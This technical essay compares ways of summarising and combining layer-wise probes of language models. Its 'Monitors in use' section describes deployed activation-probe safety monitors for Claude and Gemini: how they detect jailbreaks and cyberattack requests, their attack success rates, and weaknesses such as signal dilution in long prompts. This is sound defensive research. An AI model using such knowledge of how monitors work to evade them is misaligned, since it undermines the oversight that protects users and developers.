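Two well-known summaries come from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They probed the 24-layer BERT-large on eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing). They gave each probe a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers:

h = γ · Σ s(ℓ) · h(ℓ), for ℓ from 0 to L

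The mixing weights s(ℓ) are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the result. Training fits them together with the probe. The average layer, weighted in this way, is the centre of gravity:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a centre of 12. A centre near 12 can therefore mean that the probe relies on the middle layers or that it weights all layers about equally. Tenney and colleagues found nearly equal weights for semantic relations, such as cause and effect, so they also report how far the weights are from uniform.

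Mixing weights are a doubtful measure of a layer's importance. As *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out, training data alone determine them, so they don't show which layers matter on unseen texts. They also depend on the length of the activation vectors. If one layer's vectors are twice as long as another's, that layer has the same influence with half the weight. Because neighbouring layers have similar activations, training can also move weight between them with little effect on the predictions.

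The other summary uses held-out scores. Tenney and colleagues trained a probe on layer 0 alone, then one on a mix of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. The gain at layer ℓ is the improvement from adding that layer:

Δ(ℓ) = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), for ℓ from 1 to L

This is roughly the average depth at which the probe starts to label an example correctly. The average leaves out examples that the probe can already label correctly from the embeddings and examples that it never labels correctly.

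The tasks follow the same general order in both summaries, with parts of speech first, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference last. But the depths differ. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that shallow cues are enough for most examples, and that harder ones need later layers. The largest weights tended to fall on, or just after, the last layers that still improved the score.

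The order also holds only on average. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying Toronto as the thing being smoked. They therefore identified its semantic role before settling on its entity type, which reverses the average order.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this work and concluded that the empirical evidence for a separation into a pipeline is not conclusive. Their probe, GridLoc, also takes into account token positions, training rounds and random seeds. With it, they found regularities stronger than those associated with depth. Their objection applies to any average layer. A difference of one or two layers between tasks means little unless it is larger than the difference between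 two training runs.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, ask where information useful for the task emerges rather than which layer scores highest. They measure each layer's gain over the previous layer and its contribution to the overall result. These measures are better suited to studying where information forms than the highest-scoring layer is, because a layer can score well merely by preserving information from earlier layers. However, gains are noisier than scores because each gain is the difference between two measurements.

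### One curve, five answers

Leung's probe for sentiment combined with negation, in the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B, gives a curve on which to compare the summaries. The gains here are differences between neighbouring layers:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gain | – | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

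Accuracy then stays at the ceiling. The gains sum to 0.50, and the gains multiplied by their layer numbers sum to 2.15, so the gain-weighted mean layer is 2.15/0.50 = 4.3. This calculation applies the expected-layer formula to single-layer scores, whereas Tenney and colleagues applied it to cumulative probes.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports another kind of average beside the peak, in which each layer counts in proportion to its accuracy:

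centre of mass = Σ ℓ · accuracy(ℓ) / Σ accuracy(ℓ)

If accuracy is 1.00 from layer 8 to layer 26, the same curve gives these results:

| Summary | Layer |
|---|---|
| First layer with the highest accuracy | 8 |
| Earliest layer within 0.05 of the highest accuracy | 6 |
| Layer with the largest gain | 4 |
| Gain-weighted mean layer | 4.3 |
| Accuracy-weighted mean layer | 13.9 |

The accuracy-weighted mean barely reflects the rise. A flat curve over the same layers would give 13.0, so a climb from chance to perfect accuracy moves the result by less than one layer. The mean would be just as uninformative for grammatical inflection, which Li and Subramani could decode about equally well at every depth. Subtracting the lowest score first, as Tikhomirova and Wulff do, gives 15.1 for Leung's curve, because the long plateau still gets most of the weight.

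Layer 6 is a reasonable choice for someone who wants a working probe. The margin of 0.05 is about three of Leung's 64 test prompts, and it serves the same purpose as listing every layer within one standard error of the best. The gain-weighted mean of 4.3 describes the middle of the rise, but at layer 4 the probe still gets more than a quarter of the prompts wrong.

When the gain-weighted mean is calculated from single-layer scores, a fall at a late layer can lower it sharply, because the negative gain is multiplied by a large layer number. If Leung's probe had got one more prompt wrong at layer 26, the mean would have dropped from 4.3 to 3.6, even though the earlier rise was unchanged. A larger fall can move the mean to a depth where the probe is barely better than guessing. For example, if accuracy is 0.51, 0.52, 0.55, 0.78, 0.91 and 0.70 at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, the mean is 8.8,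 and accuracy at layer 8 is only 0.52.

Cumulative probes largely avoid this, because a probe with access to layers 20 and 24 can put no weight on layer 24. If the score in this example stayed at 0.91 after layer 20, the mean would be 16.8, in the middle of the steep rise. But Tenney and colleagues saw scores drop when they added the last one or two layers. They attribute the drop to overfitting, even though each added layer gives the probe only one more weight.

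### What a layer adds to a baseline

A high score at layer 10 may come entirely from word identity, which a probe on the embeddings could extract just as well. Comparing the scores of the two probes does not show whether layer 10 adds anything, because both might get 90% of the examples right but fail on different ones. In that case, the two sets of vectors complement each other.

Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, tests this directly. It extends usable information, the amount that a given family of classifiers can extract, to two inputs. Let B be a baseline such as the word embeddings, R the activations at the layer in question, and Y the label. The quantity of interest is

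I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B and R)

The first term is the uncertainty left by the best probe given only the baseline. The second is the uncertainty left by the best probe given both the baseline and the layer. In practice, a researcher trains both probes and compares their average penalties on held-out texts.

When Hewitt and colleagues used context-free word embeddings as the baseline, they found that part of speech was accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. Word identity alone is usually enough to determine part of speech, and counting these easier cases in the score favours early layers. The baseline accounts for them, leaving harder cases such as deciding whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence.

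The difference would be clear on Leung's two tasks. For plain sentiment, a probe on the embeddings already scored 1.000, so conditioning on them would leave nothing for later layers to add. For sentiment combined with negation, the embeddings did not help a linear probe, so the rise up to layer 8 would remain.

How much a layer adds depends on the baseline, since it may add a lot of information beyond the embeddings but none beyond the previous layer. Using the previous layer as the baseline isolates the latest update, because the two layers' vectors together contain the same information as the previous vector and the update. The probe that reads both inputs has more weights than the baseline probe, so with few training examples it can do worse on held-out texts and give a negative estimate. The true value cannot be negative, because the larger probe could always give the extra input zero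 weight.

### What a probe gains from several layers

The most direct way to combine layers is to concatenate their vectors, which means to join them end to end, and train one linear probe on the result. For a given token, this probe computes

w(0) · h(0) + w(1) · h(1) + … + w(L) · h(L)

A probe with weights for every layer can give each layer's update to the residual stream a different total weight. The update from layer 5 is part of every vector from h(5) onward, so its total weight is w(5) + w(6) + … + w(L), while the total for layer 6 leaves out w(5). An ordinary probe at layer 20 applies the same weights to every update up to layer 20 and has no access to later ones.

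Giving a probe separate weights for each layer helps if a later layer cancels a useful signal, or if the same direction has different meanings at different depths. If all the useful signals are easy to read together at one layer, the additional weights mainly make it easier for the probe to overfit the training data. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a single-layer probe has 4,096 weights, and a probe on all 32 layers has 131,072.

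Averaging the scores of separately trained probes adds less room to overfit, because each probe learns from one layer only. But averaging reduces noise only as far as the probes make different mistakes. Suppose that ten probes are equally good, and that the noise in any two of them has a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of the averaged noise is

√(1/10 + 9/10 × 0.8) = 0.91

times that of one probe. If one probe puts the two classes two standard deviations apart, averaging raises AUROC from 0.92 to only 0.94. With independent noise, the average would separate the classes almost perfectly.

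*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) limits the number of weights by choosing which layers to concatenate. It starts with the layer that does best in cross-validation and goes down the ranking, adding a layer only if performance improves. It breaks ties in favor of more stable combinations and those with fewer layers. Trying more combinations makes it more likely that the best score is partly due to chance, so the final probe needs to be tested on texts not used in the search.

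### Comparisons with a well-chosen layer

Many studies compare the combined probe with a probe on the last layer, which is often a weak baseline. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) reports both this comparison and a stricter one. Its method, CLAP, predicts whether a model's answer to a question is false. It takes the activations at the end of the answer, compresses each layer's vector to 128 numbers, and feeds the resulting vectors as a sequence into a small transformer. Attention lets the classifier combine the layers differently for different answers.

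For the stricter comparison, the researchers trained a separate probe on every layer and tested all the methods on new subjects. They used twenty pairs of datasets, training on one and testing on another, for example on general trivia and then on which country a city is in. One rival used the layer with the best validation score in the training domain. Another chose a layer for each answer, taking the probe with the most confident prediction. The table gives CLAP's percentage gain in AUROC over each rival:

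| Model | Last layer | Best layer in validation | Most confident layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4.9 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.1 | 1.3 | −1.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | −1.6 | −2.2 |

CLAP's average gain is 3.9% over the last layer, but only 1.4% over the layer that did best in validation and 0.7% over the most confident layer. On Llama 3.1, the newest of the five models, both methods that choose a single layer did better than CLAP. Most of the apparent benefit of using several layers therefore comes from being able to use layers other than the last.

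The scores on new subjects can also be too low for such gains to matter. On Llama 7B, where Suresh and colleagues give absolute figures for two of these tests, CLAP reached 57.4 and 55.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing. They also compared it there with a simpler classifier that concatenates the layers:

| Probe on Llama 7B | Parameters | Trivia | Search questions | Trivia to cities | Search questions to cities |
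|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenated layers | 16.9 million | 83.1 | 87.1 | 57.5 | 53.9 |
| CLAP | 1.1 million | 82.0 | 86.6 | 57.4 | 55.8 |

Concatenation was slightly better on familiar subjects. CLAP was 1.9 points better in one of the two tests on a new subject, but its scores in that test had a standard deviation of 2.6 across three training runs. CLAP's clearer advantage is that it needs far fewer parameters than the full concatenation.

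A more recent comparison gives mixed results. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compares a linear probe on one layer, at a relative depth of 0.8, with a probe that reads a compressed form of all layers. The single-layer probe was slightly better at recognising unsafe exchanges on two safety datasets, with AUROCs of 96.5 against 94.9 and 88.6 against 87.5. The all-layer probe was better at predicting from the first 128 tokens whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, with 81.8 against 77.9. The compression may also have affected these scores, so neither difference is necessarily due to the number of layers.

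Reading all layers is also useful when the layer is hard to choose, for instance when a probe has to move from one model to another. Models differ in their number of layers and the size of their vectors, so the weights of an ordinary probe do not fit a new model. The compressed form that Bakker and Louizos use solves this with a fixed set of example texts, called anchors:

1. Run a text through the model and concatenate its vectors from all layers.
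2. Do the same for each anchor.
3. Record the angle between the text's long vector and that of each anchor.
4. Train the probe on these angles.

With 300 anchors, a model of any size gives 300 numbers per text. Moving the probe to a new model requires only running the anchors through that model, without collecting labels or choosing a layer. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probe's advantage over chance, but the results varied with the task. Mean AUROC fell only from 96.2 to 95.9 on two-option multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, but from 89.1 to 72.5 on TruthfulQA.

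The angle between two concatenated vectors depends most on the layers where the vectors are longest, because their dot product is the sum of the dot products at each layer. If both vectors are twice as long at layer 30 as at layer 10, and the angle between them is the same at both layers, layer 30 contributes four times as much to the sum. Since activations tend to grow with depth, a method that includes every layer may still depend mostly on the late ones.

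### Monitors in use

The strongest result in favour of using many layers comes from a monitor for Anthropic's Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful information despite its safeguards. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe takes the concatenated activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 as input and gives a score at every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

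They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break the safeguards. No exchanges from these people had been used to train a classifier. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

This test uses new attackers, so its result is more convincing than a gain on familiar data. It also measures performance at the very low false-alarm rate that a deployed monitor needs. AUROC averages over all thresholds and can hide a difference at that rate, which may be one reason Bakker and Louizos saw no benefit from using all layers on their safety datasets. Another may be that their all-layer probe uses only angles, whereas the probe for Claude uses the activations themselves. Using the activations requires many more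 weights, but Cunningham and colleagues found that training on more than about a quarter of their exchanges did not improve the probe, so it probably had enough data.

Using several layers adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

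In the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Testers spent 1,736 hours trying to break the system and found one serious vulnerability. These results are for the probe and the larger classifier together, so they do not show how much reading all layers contributes.

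*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses only one fixed layer, from the middle of the model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its improvements are in how the probes combine tokens. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where a harmful passage can be a small part of the text. One remedy was to take the highest token score instead of the average, so that thousands of harmless tokens could not dilute the signal.

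Their best probes performed about as well as classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since deployed monitors informed by the findings. A single layer can therefore be good enough for practical use. The two companies tested different models and kinds of misuse, so their results don't show which design is better.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also used one layer, number 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, chosen by cross-validation. A later run of the same procedure favoured layer 30, but the researchers kept 31. For a monitor, such a small change did not justify retraining the probes. If uncertainty about the layer is the only reason to combine layers, it is worth first checking whether the neighbouring layers work equally well.

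### Features learned across layers

Sparse autoencoders learn their dictionaries of features without labels. If researchers train one separately at each layer, the dictionaries can contain many near-copies of a feature that persists in the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to learn one dictionary for several layers at once. The activation of feature i on a given token is

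f(i) = ReLU(Σ e(i, ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(i))

The sum runs over the layers, e(i, ℓ) is the vector that the crosscoder uses to detect the feature at layer ℓ, b(i) is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each layer's vector from the same feature activations:

reconstruction of h(ℓ) = Σ f(i) · d(i, ℓ) + a constant vector, summed over the features

Training minimises the reconstruction error at all layers together, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The length of d(i, ℓ) shows how strongly feature i appears at layer ℓ, and the vector's direction can change with depth, so a crosscoder describes a feature across layers without anyone having to choose one.

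This profile is limited evidence of where a concept forms. Each feature has one activation per token for all layers, so the ratio between its strength at layer 10 and at layer 20 is the same for every text. A crosscoder can represent a feature that appears early in easy sentences and late in hard ones, like the labels that changed with context in BERT, only by splitting it into several features. And if the crosscoder detects features from all layers together, information from layer 20 can help determine the activation of a feature that the profile shows at layer 5.

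Crosscoders also need more weights than probes. Each feature has a detection vector and a reconstruction vector for every layer. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that makes 262,144 weights per feature, twice as many as a linear probe on all 32 layers. The extra weights may be worthwhile for someone who wants to find features without knowing in advance what to look for. For detecting a known concept, a crosscoder should be compared with a probe trained on labelled examples at a well-chosen layer and tested on new texts.

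### The path through the layers

A text's vectors at successive layers form a path, and some methods use its shape. In Chain-of-Embedding, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, the researcher averages the activations over the tokens of an answer at each layer. For every pair of neighbouring layers, two quantities describe the path:

step length = ‖h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)‖

angle = arccos( h(ℓ) · h(ℓ+1) / (‖h(ℓ)‖ ‖h(ℓ+1)‖) )

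The step length is the size of the update the layer added, and the angle is how far that update turned the vector. Wang and colleagues combine these quantities into a score for how likely the answer is to be correct. The method needs no labelled answers or training, so it cannot overfit as a large probe can.

One could also train a classifier on the lengths and angles. For a 32-layer model with an embedding layer, its input would be 64 numbers per answer, compared with more than 130,000 for the concatenated vectors. The small input reduces the risk of overfitting but leaves out the directions of the steps. If true and false statements move through the layers in equally long steps and turn by the same angles but end up in different places, a simple probe at the last layer could distinguish them, while the path measures cannot.

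For the same reason, a path score cannot show which concept the model represents. Hard questions, unusual wording and long answers might all change the path, so a test on new data should vary them separately from correctness. CLAP also processes the layers as a sequence, but its input is a compressed version of each vector. It can use directions as well as changes between layers, though it needs labels and about a million parameters.

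### Choosing a method

| Question | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which layer should a simple probe read? | Layer sweep with separate validation texts | Several layers may work equally well |
| How early can a probe do nearly as well as at its best? | Earliest layer within a stated margin | The answer changes with the margin |
| Around which depth does the score rise? | Expected layer from cumulative probes | One average can hide two separate rises |
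| Does the score rise more than once? | The full curve, or Henry's allocation zones | The count depends on thresholds |
| What does a layer add to the words or to earlier layers? | Conditional probing | The answer depends on the baseline |
| How accurately can the activations predict a label? | A combined probe, compared with the best validated layer | Its weights do not show where the concept forms |
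| Which features persist across layers? | Crosscoder | Each feature has the same depth profile in every text |
| Does the processing of an answer look unusual? | Path lengths and angles | They do not identify a concept |
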